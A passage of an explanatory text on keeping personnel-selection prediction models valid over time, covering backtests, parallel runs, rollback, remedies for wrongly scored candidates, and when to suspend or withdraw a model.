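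The choice of questions may also help. In *Item Selection Counts*, Reiter-Palmon and Connelly (2000) note that keys typically lose validity in new samples, particularly over time. They built several keys to predict the grades and leadership of 1,969 university students. Keys that used only questions with a theoretical link to the outcome lost little validity when the researchers applied them to students whose data they had not used to build the keys. But those students had entered university with the others, so the experiment was a better test of whether the keys relied on chance than of whether they would lose validity over time.

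These studies don't support a standard expiry date for a personnel model. An institution has to measure how quickly its own model ages.

### Testing and releasing an update

The most direct measurement is a backtest on later cohorts, like those IDA ran on RPM-A at many forecast dates. Analysts can use such tests to see which option would have worked best in several past years, such as leaving the model alone, recalibrating it, or retraining it on three years of data or on all available data.

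Armies have suitable data for testing whether a model stays valid because they take in similar groups every year. Mael and Hirsch used biographical questionnaires from 2,565 cadets in two consecutive classes at the US Military Academy to predict leadership performance in four successive rating periods. With data like these, an analyst can build a scoring key on one class, test it on the next, and see whether its validity falls from the first rating period to the fourth.

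Even if an updated model passes this test, the school should run it in parallel with the old one before relying on it. Both models score every candidate, but only the old model's scores affect decisions. Once results arrive, the school can compare the models using the cases where they disagreed. Suppose 200 people have results, the models agreed about 160 of them, and the new model was right about 26 of the other 40. Its overall accuracy is then six percentage points higher than the old model's. But two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so the school should probably continue the comparison.

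A parallel run also shows whom an update would affect. Suppose the old model is wrong about 200 of every 1,000 people and the new model is wrong about 180. The new model might correct 60 errors and make 40 new ones, so predictions would change for 100 people to produce 20 fewer errors. If most of the 40 new errors were in one branch, the update would help the force as a whole but harm that branch.

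The old model's decisions limit what a parallel run can show. After the syllabus change, a retrained course model would prefer Bs, but the school could not test that preference while it followed the old scores and admitted only As.

For every score, the school should record the version of the model, the versions of the programs that prepared the data, the person's inputs on that day, the threshold and the final decision. It should also keep a working copy of each old version and check that the copy reproduces the recorded scores. If an update is faulty, staff can then restore the previous version (a rollback) within hours.

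Returning to the previous version of a model works for a software fault, such as a program that splits words in the wrong place. It doesn't help with the new syllabus, because the school trained the previous version on data from the old syllabus too. It can also fail if the old model needs an input that no longer exists. For example, a version that needs results from the six-event fitness test can't score a soldier who has taken only the five-event test, unless analysts first convert the result.

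### People whom a faulty version has already scored

Repairing a model does not correct decisions already based on its wrong scores. Suppose a software fault lowered the score of every candidate with a certain form, and the school filled 300 places before anyone noticed. Staff can use the version records and the inputs from that time to score all the candidates again. They find that 25 of the places should have gone to candidates who missed out.

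The school should tell the first 25 what happened, offer them places in the next class without making them compete again, and remove the rejection from their files. Taking places away from the other 25 would punish them for the school's mistake, so it is better to let them finish unless the course is dangerous for someone who is unprepared.

Giving an officer a late place on the course may not undo all the harm. If the officer needs the course before a promotion board meets, a six-month delay could make them miss the promotion as well. The board would need to know that the school caused the delay, or the officer would need a second hearing.

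Staff can find the affected decisions faster if they know how far a fault could have moved scores. For example, if a fixed threshold decides the result and the fault moved scores by at most five points, it could have changed the result only for people who scored within five points of the threshold. Human reviewers can start with those cases.

Rescoring people works only if a correct score existed at the time. When the syllabus changed, the course model still worked as designed, but its scores were out of date. For every 1,000 candidates, the school turned away 200 Bs. Of these, 110 would have passed, but nobody can tell which ones. The fairest remedy is to let all 200 apply again.

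Corrections also have to reach every copy of a score, including those in spreadsheets, dashboards and later evaluations. Analysts should mark the affected decisions in the training data, since a future model trained on them could repeat the error.

### Suspending a model before results arrive

Sometimes an institution knows that a policy will change the outcome but has no results under the new rules. When the new syllabus starts, for example, no one will finish the course for six months, and the school has to decide whether to keep using the course model's scores during that time.

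The answer depends on what it would use instead. Gelder and colleagues advise institutions that are considering a model to compare it with current practice, and the same comparison is necessary before suspending one. The table shows how many people would graduate if the school had 800 places for 1,000 candidates. (The figures for the board of instructors are invented.)

| Who fills the 800 places | If the new syllabus makes no difference | If As pass at 50% and Bs at 55% |
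|---|---|---|
| Course model | 560 | 400 |
| Lottery | 512 | 408 |
| Board of instructors | 530 | 430 |

The model would produce 48 more graduates than a lottery if nothing has changed, and eight fewer if the syllabus has reversed the order of the groups. If those are the only two possibilities, the school should choose the model over a lottery unless it is at least 86% sure that the order has reversed. The model would produce 30 more graduates than the board if nothing has changed and 30 fewer if the order has reversed, so the school should switch to the board if it thinks a reversal is more likely than not.

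Counting graduates leaves out two arguments for suspending the model. The model turns away every B, so all the harm from a wrong guess about the syllabus falls on one group. A lottery would admit about 160 Bs, and their results would show whether the order had changed.

The calculation requires an estimate of the alternative's errors, which institutions often lack. Interviews are a common alternative, but Kettlitz's review of research on them found very mixed results. In one study, interviewers' decisions did not predict performance at all. In two others, interview scores correlated with performance at 0.42 and 0.61. Most of the favourable evidence came from structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions. A school that stopped interviewing years ago might also have nobody left who knows how to do it well.

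Comparisons with an existing method can also be misleading. Kettlitz tested a scoring key for nursing home staff and concluded that it was significantly better than the company's own hiring method. He estimated the company's success rate at 37% from its annual staff turnover of 171%. But he measured the key by the share of people it classified correctly, in a sample split almost equally between long-serving and short-serving staff. A coin toss would have classified about half of them correctly, which is also better than 37%. A fair test would have applied both methods to the same applicants and counted the same kinds of error.

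The school could set these conditions for suspending the model before any results arrive:

- an official change affects the teaching, the pass standard or a predictor the model relies on heavily;
- staff can't correct for the change by converting a field;
- a wrong decision would be hard to reverse;
- the alternative would probably do better, given what instructors know about the change.

The first two conditions should trigger a review, and the other two should decide its result. A review may lead to a restriction instead of a full suspension. For instance, the school could use the scores to add candidates to the interview list but not to remove any. It could also keep using the model to plan accommodation, as long as planners allowed for between 510 and 640 graduates per 1,000 candidates.

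Before suspending the model, the school should write down the conditions for reinstating it, or the suspension may become permanent by default. Suppose the school requires 100 results from each group, which would give each pass rate a standard error of about five percentage points. If it admits 30 people a month in the usual proportions, only six will be Bs, and reaching 100 will take 17 months. If it admits equal numbers from each group, reaching 100 will take seven months. In both cases, the school must then wait six months for the last class to finish.

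Some withdrawals should be permanent. The decision a model supported may no longer exist, as happened when the Army ended the assessment for which AutoCSL chose candidates. The institution may be unable to collect the outcomes it needs to check the model. An accurate model may also improve results too little to be worth using. After retraining, the course model would correctly score As at 50% and Bs at 55%. If the school gave places to all 200 Bs and 600 of the As, it would get 410 graduates, two more than from a lottery.

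Withdrawing a model also means removing its scores from dashboards and personnel files, so that nobody continues to act on them. The school should still keep a restricted copy of the model and its records for as long as people can appeal against decisions based on its scores.
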